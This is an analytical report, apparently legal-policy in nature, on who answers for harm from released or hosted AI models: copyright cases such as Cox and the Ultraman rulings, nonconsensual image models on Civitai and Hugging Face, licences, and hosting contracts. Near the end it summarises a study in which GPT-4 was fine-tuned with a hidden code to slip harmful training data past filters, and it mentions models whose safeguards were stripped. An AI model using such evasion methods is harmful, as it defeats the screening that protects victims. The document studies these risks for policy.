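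Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She objected that a provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admits that a competitor cut him off for piracy. She would also have kept aiding and abetting as a ground of liability for defendants who intend to help a wrong succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, a person who gives someone a gun, knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox knew which connection had been used for piracy but not who in the household had used it, so Sotomayor thought it could not have intended to help any particular infringer.

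The majority's rule almost completely protects a repository from this kind of copyright claim. A site that lists millions of ordinary models has obvious lawful uses, so it could ignore repeated complaints about one file without becoming liable for contributory infringement. The risk would be greater for a site that offers only tools for copying other people's cartoon characters.

The clinic's claim is not about copyright, so Sotomayor's account of aiding and abetting fits it better. C knew nothing about the subscriber. But D differs from Cox in the respects that Sotomayor relied on, because it can connect each request to an account and can refuse to answer. If one of D's staff had read the request about the clinic and left the account open, a court might infer that D meant to help. If nobody had read it, D would only have been indifferent, which is not enough to make it liable. Hosts therefore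 have a legal reason not to look at what their customers do.

### The Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have been more willing to consider what a host should have known. Their main cases concern the Japanese television superhero Ultraman and the Shanghai company that licenses him in China.

In Hangzhou, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development sued a platform where users could train, share and run LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small add-on files that steer a large image model towards a particular style or character. Users trained a LoRA on Ultraman by uploading pictures of him, choosing one of the platform's base models and adjusting the settings. Other users could then combine the LoRA with a base model to generate recognisable pictures of Ultraman. According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the platform argued that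 it supplied a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that its users had chosen the training pictures, and that it removed infringing content after complaints.

In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement, for reasons set out in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025). The court accepted that the platform had not infringed directly and did not necessarily have to check uploads in advance. But the platform had adapted open-source models for its own customers, charged for membership and rewarded users who published LoRAs, so it had to take more care than the developers of those models. Ultraman was famous, and unauthorised pictures of him appeared on the platform's home page. The harm was also foreseeable, because an Ultraman LoRA reliably produces Ultraman, unlike a general image model, whose output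 is hard to predict, and anyone on the site could reuse the LoRA.

Fourth, the court considered what the platform had done to prevent infringement. Its user agreement said it would not review uploads. After the lawsuit began, the platform blocked the content and started checking for infringement, which convinced the court that it could have done so earlier. This part of the reasoning is awkward because a platform that improves its precautions after a complaint creates evidence against itself. American courts generally don't let claimants use such improvements to prove carelessness.

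The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant wanted. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the court refused a broader order to delete users' material, and that a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

*SCLA v AI Company*, decided by the Guangzhou Internet Court in February 2024, is closer to D's situation. The defendant's website generated pictures by sending prompts to another firm's model. It produced pictures of Ultraman when the claimant typed "Ultraman", and of Ultraman with long hair when the claimant asked for that. The court held the company liable for copying and adapting the character. This is possibly the first ruling anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

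The company argued that China's 2023 rules on generative AI did not apply to it because it had not developed the model. The court disagreed because the rules count as a provider anyone who offers a generative AI service by connecting to someone else's program. King & Wood Mallesons' *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* lists three precautions that the court found missing: a way for copyright owners to complain, a reminder to users to respect other people's rights, and labels identifying the company's pictures as AI-generated.

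By the time of the trial, the company had started filtering keywords, but other words connected with Ultraman still produced pictures of him. The court ordered it to keep filtering until no Ultraman-related prompt produced a substantially similar picture, and to pay 10,000 yuan. It refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. The court therefore required the host to fix what it controlled. It did not have to decide what the model's developer owed, since the developer was not a defendant.

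The English court that held Stability AI responsible for a model it hosted had an easier case, because Stability had supported the training. The Guangzhou company, as far as the judgment shows, only bought access to a finished model. In China, D probably could not excuse itself by saying that A and B made the model.

In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a user had trained and published a LoRA of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. In November 2025, a Shanghai court held the user liable but not the platform that hosted the LoRA.

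| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Sent prompts to another firm's model | Let users train, share and run LoRAs | Let users train, share and run LoRAs |
| Precautions | Incomplete keyword filter, no complaint channel | Refused to review uploads, acted only after the lawsuit began | Warned users, handled complaints, removed models promptly, updated its screening |
| Host's liability | Direct | For contributing to users' infringement | None |

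Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, conclude that Chinese platforms need not screen what users upload, but must take reasonable measures against infringement they know or ought to know about. Unlike *Cox*, this rule gives a host a reason to be alert to infringement. It would still help the clinic only against D. The purpose of a LoRA with Ultraman on its cover is obvious, whereas B's version looked like any other coding assistant.

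### Models for making sexual images of real people

Some image models are advertised for a much more harmful purpose, making sexual pictures of a real person without that person's consent. The people who make and share these models rarely expect to be held responsible for the results. Hosts have had several years to deal with such models, which makes them a useful test of what hosts can and will do.

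*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines 14 months of "bounties" on Civitai, in which users offer rewards for new models and images. It finds that some users requested explicit deepfakes, which Civitai's rules already prohibited. Civitai took stronger measures in 2025, under pressure from payment companies. It first made models of real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. That May, it still lost the ability to take card payments. Within days it banned models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports.

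Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich counted at least 50,000 deleted models. But Civitai had given the uploaders a short period before the ban, which volunteers used to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how the volunteers uploaded the copies to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" and built a separate website to help people find them.

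Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent. The company removed some nudification tools after press reports, but in 2026 it still hosted many others, including more than a dozen from one user designed to make nude images of prominent people in and around politics (Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*).

Bouchaud and Semenzin audited Spaces, where Hugging Face has more control than it has over downloads. They used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. They then took the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces and prompted each to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so at the first attempt.

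To find out what people wanted from such apps, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50) concerned a child. An AI model classified the requests, with some checks by hand, and nobody knows how many of the people pictured were real. The Spaces had no sexual branding, so the way the researchers advertised them doesn't explain the results.

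The findings led France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, to refer the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). US Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face questions, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). One was about the company's reported position that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

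That may be true, since thousands of people write Spaces in different ways and Hugging Face would have to insert a filter into each. But an August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce such images, without monitoring its visitors. Hugging Face could suspend the Spaces that fail, but it would have to repeat the test because a creator could change the code after passing.

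Until recently, the law dealt mainly with intimate images themselves. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it does not cover the models that make them. Transformer reported in 2026 that the UK had passed a law against distributing tools for making such images but had not yet brought it into force.

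The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making either. The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts in place, but the ban should make reports to hosts far more effective. An undressing app can now be illegal in itself, so once Hugging Face receives a precise report about one, it can no longer claim not to know of anything unlawful. Whether the ban covers LoRAs is less certain, because it applies to AI systems and a LoRA does nothing until someone loads it into a program with a base model.

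### How much can host duties achieve?

A few large sites supply models to many people, and a regulator can find the companies that run them much more easily than it can find thousands of anonymous uploaders. Civitai's deletions also show that a host can act quickly when it has a strong enough reason.

Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million models, too many for experts to examine, and this scale is the usual objection to holding a host responsible. But it could start with the most popular models and those whose names or tags reveal their purpose. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face has removed a model that its maker marketed for cyberattacks. B's version would have no such tag, because B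 didn't know about the missing refusals. C could detect the problem only by testing the model with a standard set of harmful requests, which it could do automatically for any model that passed a certain number of downloads. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes it harder for Hugging Face to argue that it can't afford such checks.

Strict duties would also lead hosts to delete too much, since leaving a file up might be much riskier for them than wrongly removing it. Hugging Face removed models of Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The models Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. Uncensored models also have legitimate uses in security research. So it makes sense to require removal only when a file's unlawful purpose is clear, and to use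 warnings or age checks for the rest. The Digital Services Act also requires hosts to give uploaders reasons for a removal, which at least lets uploaders object.

Users can move to another host, as they did from Civitai, but the 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face were only about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted, and people could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity's name. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, also restricted such models under the same pressure from payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Hosts could make moving harder by sharing lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Civitai already identifies its models by hash, and Wagner and Cetinic have a list for the deleted ones, so Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies at upload. An uploader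 can get around this by changing a single number in the file, although many wouldn't bother. Hosts should also block a dangerous file before notifying its owner, so that people don't have time to archive it.

No host can delete copies that people have already downloaded. This matters a lot for image LoRAs, which run on an ordinary gaming computer, and less for the largest language models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, many times what a home graphics card can hold. Most people who want to use a model that large need an inference host, so duties on companies like D would affect far more of the model's use than duties on C would. A determined attacker could still rent powerful computers and run a private copy. The rental company would then be the only host left, and it would normally know even less than C about what the customer was running.

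## Should those who profit from a model answer for it?

A company that unknowingly rents computers to an attacker still gets paid, and under a benefit test that payment can be a reason to hold it responsible. Supporters of the test argue that if a firm keeps the gains from a risky activity while strangers like the dental clinic bear the losses, the strangers are in effect subsidising the firm. They also argue that a firm that profits tends to have the money to compensate victims and the ability to make the activity safer.

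### Employers, enterprises and beneficiaries

Both arguments are much older than AI. In *Hern v Nichols*, from around 1700, a merchant's overseas agent had sold a buyer one kind of silk as another. The English judge John Holt made the merchant pay, although the merchant himself had deceived nobody. Somebody had to bear the loss, and Holt thought it should be the person who had employed and trusted the cheat. In *Duncan v Findlater* (1839), Lord Brougham explained that an employer answers for a servant's acts because they are "done for my benefit and under my direction". Employers usually meet both the benefit and control tests, so these cases don't show whether benefit alone would be enough.

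Enterprise liability extends the idea to the ordinary accidents of a business. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even if they had not been careless, because they can guard against hazards better than the public can. He added that they can insure against the hazards that remain and spread the cost among their customers. His colleagues decided the case on ordinary negligence, but the court adopted his view in 1963.

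However, enterprise liability doesn't always require a profit. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship damaged a drydock by opening its valves. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, but he held it liable because an organisation cannot fairly disown accidents characteristic of its activities. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held a non-profit children's home liable for an employee's abuse of children and refused to exempt charities.

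The "beneficiary pays" principle in ethics goes further, since it can apply to people who did not run the activity they benefit from. Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who innocently gain from an injustice can owe its victims something. He thinks it is inconsistent to condemn an act as unjust and then refuse to undo its effects because one has gained from them. Edward Page defends a similar principle for sharing the costs of climate change in *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012).

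Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to a related idea, that people must contribute towards benefits they accept from others. If your neighbours set up a loudspeaker and entertain the street, he wrote, you don't owe them a day's work for having listened. This is a reasonable defence for a developer whose reputation happens to improve when strangers fine-tune its model, but a poor one for firm A, which wrote a fee into its licence.

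The amount owed also differs, because an employer owes the whole loss and a beneficiary normally owes no more than it gained. Suppose the clinic lost $300,000, the attacker paid D $20 for one month's subscription, and A's licence entitles it to 5% of D's income. A would owe $300,000 under the employer's rule but only $1 under the beneficiary's rule. American securities law is one of the few areas of law where someone can owe money merely because they benefited. Courts there apply something like the beneficiary's rule and can order an innocent person to hand back the proceeds of somebody else's fraud.

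### Profit and control in copyright law

The most developed benefit test is in American copyright law. A company is "vicariously" liable for someone else's infringement if it profits directly from it and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The company need not know about the infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* explains.

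In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit traced the doctrine to employer liability. Courts still use a 1963 comparison between a landlord and a dance hall owner. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant is not liable for the tenant's copyright infringement. A dance hall owner is liable for a band's unlicensed songs because the owner controls the premises and the songs bring in customers.

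| Defendant | How it made money | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|
| Department store (1963) | A percentage of sales by an independent record counter in its shops | It earned money from every bootleg record and could supervise the counter |
| Swap meet (1996) | Admission, parking and food | Bootleg records attracted customers, so the claim could go ahead |
| Napster, a music-sharing service (2001) | Future income that depended on gaining users | Pirated music attracted users |
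| America Online (2004) | Subscriptions | Nothing showed that customers joined or stayed for the pirated material |
| Visa and MasterCard (2007) | Fees on card payments | They could not control the websites that sold stolen pictures |
| Cox (2024) | Flat monthly fees | Nothing showed that customers joined or paid more in order to infringe |

The music companies had evidence that Cox wanted to keep infringing customers. One employee had written that a repeat infringer should get another chance because he paid $317.63 a month. Subscribers with at least 20 infringement notices also paid more on average than those with one or two. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that Cox would have received the same fees if everybody had stopped infringing, and that people also buy fast connections for lawful streaming and games. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in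 May 2025, agrees, arguing that a landlord who doesn't want to lose rent by evicting a tenant has no financial interest in the tenant's infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court later considered only whether Cox had contributed to the infringement, so it left this part of the ruling in place.

In the card companies' case, Visa and MasterCard earned a fee when somebody bought stolen pictures with a card. The majority found that the companies didn't have enough control, because the websites could have gone on infringing without card payments, so it didn't decide whether the fee was a direct financial benefit. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that the companies could stop the sales by refusing to process them. In 2025, pressure from payment companies helped bring about Civitai's ban on models of real people, which suggests that he was right about their practical power.

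The clinic couldn't use this doctrine, because its loss didn't involve copyright. Even in a copyright case, D's position would differ from the dance hall's. The Department of Justice points out that a hall might be liable for the band it hires without being liable for customers who record the concert on their phones. D's subscriber is likewise a customer, not someone D hired.

### Llama, a funder and a cloud company

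A developer can give a model's weights away and still earn money from them, as Meta does with Llama. In July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg said that if companies like Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama 2, Meta should get "some portion of the revenue", according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta to charge cloud providers for AI tech that it said was free*. He did not expect Meta's share to be large at first. The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reports that a court filing unredacted in March 2025 confirmed that Meta shares in hosts' revenue.

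The filing came from a lawsuit by 13 authors whose books Meta had used for training, and it did not identify the hosts that pay. The judge later made Meta's revenue forecasts public but let the company conceal its partners' names (MLex, *Meta's AI spending, projections unsealed in copyright case*, 2025). Meta forecast revenue from generative AI of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. These figures cover all of Meta's generative AI, so an outsider can't tell from them how much Meta earned from any particular host.

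If a host charges for each request, Meta's percentage of the host's income resembles the department store's share of record sales, because Meta earns slightly more whenever a customer uses Llama to commit a crime. If the host charges a flat subscription, Meta's position is more like Cox's. Meta's limited control is the greater obstacle to liability. Llama's public licence lets Meta end the agreement with a host that breaks its terms, but not see or stop individual requests.

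The authors accused Meta of vicarious infringement, arguing that Llama's users infringed copyright whenever they got an answer from it. The judge dismissed this claim early, without considering the revenue shares, because the authors had not described any infringing answer. Profit came up again when Meta argued that its training was "fair use", a defence to copyright infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Meta had developed Llama for commercial reasons even though people could download it free. The commercial purpose counted against Meta, but it carried less weight because training a model on the books was very different from reading them.

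A funder may gain staff or reputation rather than money, and courts can count gains other than direct payments. The Fourth Circuit once held a property owner liable partly because a developer's use of copied drawings could raise the value of the owner's project. Stability AI, which lent the computers for Stable Diffusion, gained goodwill and later hired one of the lead researchers. But it would have gained both even if nobody had misused the model, so they are weak evidence that it profited from the misuse.

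A cloud company that charges the market price for computing is most like the landlord. It earns more when a customer runs more requests, but it earns no more from harmful requests than from harmless ones. If it takes shares in the customer or a percentage of the customer's income, it has a larger stake in how the customer attracts business. It may also get access to the customer's plans and some say over them, which would give it control as well as benefit.

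### Measuring the benefit

Suppose D has 50,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $12 million a year in total, and 2% of them joined because the model rarely refuses requests. A court could measure A's 5% share in at least three ways.

| What counts as A's benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Its share of the attacker's single payment | $1 |
| Its share of a year's income from subscribers who wanted fewer refusals | $12,000 |
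| Its share of D's whole income for the year | $600,000 |

A's and D's accounts contain the last figure and probably the first. The middle one best fits the copyright cases, but it depends on why people subscribed, which nobody recorded. An expert could survey subscribers, or compare cancellations before and after D starts screening requests. The Fourth Circuit said the central issue is whether the infringement caused the financial benefit. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers’ Infringements*, complains that he has no idea what the court meant by a benefit that "must flow directly" from infringement, and compares the requirement to proximate causation. A careful court would therefore have to work out what caused the profit, which the firms' accounts alone can't show, before deciding who is liable.

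Savings may be easier to measure. The Department of Justice notes that a dance hall can also benefit by hiring cheaper bands that pay no royalties. If screening requests would have cost D $200,000 a year, D saved that amount by not screening them. A host that already screens requests has no such saving, so this measure distinguishes careful firms from careless ones better than income does. But a court would have to decide which precautions D should have taken, which is much the same question as in negligence.

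Firms can also change how they receive the benefit. A could replace its 5% with a fixed annual fee, which would look more like rent, or accept shares in D, free computing or data about D's customers. It could also have a non-profit affiliate publish the weights while another company in the group sells access. None of this would make the model safer. A court could respond by valuing everything the whole corporate group receives, and by treating a fixed fee as a share of income if the firms calculated it from expected use. It would need the private contracts, which A's accounts alone might not reveal.

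### Profit without power, and danger without profit

Many people who profit from a model have no realistic way to make it safer. A pension fund may own shares in A, and a cleaner may earn wages there. The law deliberately protects most such people. Shareholders receive a company's profits, but they normally lose no more than their investment if it can't pay its victims. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed instead that shareholders each pay a proportionate part of any damages the company can't afford. Investors would then have a reason to pay less for shares in dangerous companies, which would put pressure on managers.

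A developer that shares a host's income must have a contract with the host, and could use it to require screening, reports of abuse and outside inspections. A could have insisted on these terms before letting D sell access. As with a funder, a court or regulator should therefore consider the control that A could have bargained for as well as the rights it actually has. This does not apply when people download the model and run it at home, because A then has no paying partner to bargain with. Selling access directly gives a developer both income and control. Meta appeared to be moving that way by late 2025, when Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was turning towards a model that customers would pay to use.

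A benefit test also excuses a developer that publishes dangerous weights without making money from them, much as the EU's product liability rules exclude some non-commercial software. Defining benefit to include any purpose a party pursues, as the Canadian ruling against the children's home suggests, would cover that developer, but it would also cover B, which wanted to make a better coding assistant, and almost anyone who publishes anything. It would be better to demand more of firms that profit, without accepting a lack of profit as an excuse for publishing a dangerous frontier model.

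A charge based on revenue gives hosts no reason to spend more on safety. If every host had to pay 1% of its income into a compensation fund, D would pay $120,000, and so would a competitor with the same income that spends $1 million on screening. The charge could even fall most heavily on a safe service that has attracted many customers because they trust it.

The usual remedy is to vary the charge. American employers often pay more for workers' compensation insurance if their workers have had more accidents. This works for common accidents, but a frontier developer might have no catastrophes for years and then one enormous one, so its record would be a poor measure of the danger. The charge would instead have to depend on tests of the model and inspections of the firm's precautions. Firms would therefore pay into the fund because they benefit from the model, in amounts that depend largely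 on their control over it.

Even a flat charge could help victims whom nobody else will compensate. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress financed an oil spill fund largely through a tax on each barrel. The fund can pay for clean-up and damage when the spiller is unknown or doesn't pay, and the government can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The clinic is in a similar position because its attacker is anonymous and the fine-tuner has no money. It could claim from such a fund without proving which of the four firms was at fault, although the fund would still need someone to investigate those firms.

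## How do laboratories and hosts divide responsibility themselves?

Firms can agree beforehand how to divide a loss between them instead of leaving it to a court. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do this in the licence, and a company that runs a model can do it in its terms of service. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, their own policies on how to test a model and when to hold it back.

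### Licences for published weights

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, under a new Muse Model License. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. D, whose revenue is $12 million a year, could therefore sell access without negotiating with Meta, and Meta would have no occasion to ask how D screens requests.

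Other developers' conditions range from strict to almost none.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Separate agreement for larger hosts, a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, no military or critical infrastructure uses |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | A use policy, an indemnity for Meta, separate permission for companies that had over 700 million monthly users at its release |
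| Meta's Muse Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence and mark changed files |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy | The same, and obey the law |
| Some Mistral models | Mistral's non-production licence | No commercial supply without a separate licence |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | Modified MIT licence | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |

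Knowing who developed a model is not enough to know its license terms. Several companies release permissive and restricted models in the same family on the same day, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under Apache 2.0.

The copyright permission in Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, is irrevocable, so the developer can't withdraw it even if somebody uses the model to commit a crime. If A had used this licence, B would only have had to pass on a copy of the licence and mark the files it changed, which it could have done without mentioning the refusals. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google believed somebody had broken them. Google gave up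 that right for Gemma 4, though it is hard to see how it could have exercised it over a copy on somebody else's computer.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* is much more demanding. It requires everyone who uses the model to obey the law and follow Meta's use policy, and Meta applies the same conditions to fine-tuned versions. The licence also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's loss. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes it as requiring the licensee to protect Meta against "any claim by any third party" related to the licensee's use or distribution of the model.

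Suppose A had copied these terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids helping to create malware and *intentionally* removing safety measures. The subscriber broke the malware rule, but B weakened the refusals by accident, so B probably broke neither rule. The indemnity applies even if the licensee did nothing wrong. If the clinic won damages from A, A could demand the money from B because the claim was related to B's distribution of the model, and perhaps from D because the claim was also related to D's use of it.

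Under NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025, by contrast, a user's rights end automatically if the user disables a safety guardrail, or makes it less effective, without substituting a similar one. This would probably cover B's accident, if refusals count as a guardrail. It would give fine-tuners a reason to test refusals before publishing, but only if they had read the licence and expected somebody to enforce it.

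### Who can enforce a licence?

Meta's main remedy is to end the licence. The licensee must then delete the model and stop using it, according to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes. This could work against D, which runs a public business that Meta can find and sue, but it would do little about an anonymous person who runs the model at home.

Home use of very large models is also becoming easier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 408 gigabytes, so it would fit on just one of those machines with some room left. The computers are expensive, but a small criminal group could afford them, so duties on inference hosts will cover a smaller share of large-model use than they did a few years ago.

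The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many of the large AI companies, is doubtful about licences that forbid harmful uses. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that somebody would have to pay for enforcement. Restrictive terms may also push users towards less restricted models, which could be less safe.

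American courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, which are numbers produced by a training program. If it does, anyone who copies the weights without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to a licence. Otherwise, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who accepted the licence. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of Meta's model on Hugging Face, is still labelled with Meta's licence, but someone who got the file from a friend without the label could argue that they had agreed to nothing.

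Licence conditions can at least help people find out where a model came from. Moonshot's licence for the Kimi K2 models requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and Moonshot afterwards described Cursor's use of Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership through the host Fireworks AI. A developer can privately waive such a condition, even if outsiders would have benefited from it.

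### Who watches a hosted model?

When a laboratory sells its model through a cloud company, the contract between them decides who can see misuse. Anthropic's Claude is a useful example because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell it. The table shows the arrangements for ordinary use that the companies described in 2025.

| How the customer gets Claude | Who sees the prompts | Who investigates abuse | Who can end access |
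|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's automated systems | Amazon, which may question the customer | Amazon can suspend the customer |
| Through Microsoft Foundry, as first offered | Anthropic, which ran the model | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft by ending the Foundry service |

On Bedrock, Amazon ran a copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic could not access, so Anthropic did not receive the prompts. Google's service worked similarly. On Foundry, Microsoft handled access and billing while Anthropic processed the requests on its own infrastructure. Which firm monitored a customer could therefore depend on which cloud company sold them the model. In every case, Anthropic could stop offering a model altogether, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

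The Bedrock arrangement protects customers' secrets, including from Anthropic. But this means that Anthropic, which knows most about Claude's weaknesses, does not see the requests that might exploit them. An attacker could also ask for one part of a program through Bedrock and another directly from Anthropic, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic would see both requests. The two firms could reduce this problem by sharing information about suspended accounts, though an attacker could open new ones under other names.

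Cloud companies often pass on to their customers the duty to follow a laboratory's rules. Databricks, which offers Claude and several Llama models to businesses, lists each developer's licence and use policy and makes its customers responsible for complying with them. IntuitionLabs says that Amazon may apply additional terms, or a seller's own user agreement, to other companies' models on Bedrock. A small firm may therefore have to follow two sets of rules for one model, although neither the cloud company nor the laboratory has promised to check that it does.

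A company has much more power over fine-tuning that it hosts than over fine-tuning of a model it has published. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft described services that screened a customer's training data, then tested the fine-tuned model and blocked its deployment if it failed. If B had fine-tuned A's model through a service like this, the test would probably have caught the missing refusals. Screening training data is less dependable. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a simple code and used the code to hide harmful training examples from the filters. The resulting model answered harmful requests written in the code but behaved safely in ordinary tests.

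In hosting contracts, the laboratory and the customer indemnify each other. Under their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic will defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The customer covers the laboratory against claims caused by the customer breaking the use policy. Laboratories therefore accept some of the risk from their choice of training data but try to pass the risk of misuse to whoever is using the model. This roughly follows the control test, although the customer may have had no way to find the flaw that made the misuse possible.

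### Contracts and the clinic's claim

None of these contracts can take away the clinic's claim, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and the clinic did not agree to any of them. A's licence may exclude all liability to B and D, and D's terms may exclude all liability to the subscriber, but a court deciding what A owes the clinic would not apply either exclusion.

An indemnity applies only after the clinic has won. Suppose a court orders A to pay the clinic $300,000, and B has promised to cover A's losses but has only $5,000. A must still pay the clinic in full, then recovers $5,000 from B and bears the other $295,000. An indemnity from a large cloud company would be worth far more to A, but a large company is also better able to refuse to give one. The person least able to pay may sign the broadest indemnity, because a hobbyist can only accept the published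 licence or choose another model.

Contracts can still influence an outsider's case. If A's agreement with D lets A inspect D's safeguards and stop the service, the clinic can use the agreement as evidence that A had control. A's lawyers might then advise A not to ask for those powers, which is another reason for courts to consider the control A could have bargained for.

The law limits how far a company can exclude liability, even between the parties to a contract. *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more* (Bambridge, 2026) reports that Meta's terms for the agent give British consumers far more protection than American ones. British law prevents a business from excluding its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, and lets courts disregard unfair terms. These rules protect the person using the agent, but a stranger whom the agent harms needs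 a claim under tort or product liability law.

### Safety frameworks and modified models

Contracts mainly divide the cost of harm, while safety frameworks are meant to prevent it. A good framework should cover what others might do to a model after its release. The companies revise these documents often. The table shows each company's approach in 2025, except for Meta's row, which describes the October 2026 release of Muse Spark Open.

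| Company | How it considered later modification |
|---|---|
| Meta | Gave the open version extra safety training and tested it against the company's thresholds for release |
| OpenAI | Required a new assessment if publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning made the old one inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind | Tested models with tools and other additions, to estimate what people might build with them |
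| Anthropic | Tested versions without refusal training, and considered what a realistic attacker could gain by fine-tuning |
| Microsoft | Included fine-tuning to bring out dangerous abilities in its deeper tests |
| Amazon | Listed resistance to malicious fine-tuning by customers among its safeguards |

Anthropic's method is the most relevant to B, even though Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals, so it measured what the model could do without refusals. OpenAI made the same assumption when it trained a test version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the model.

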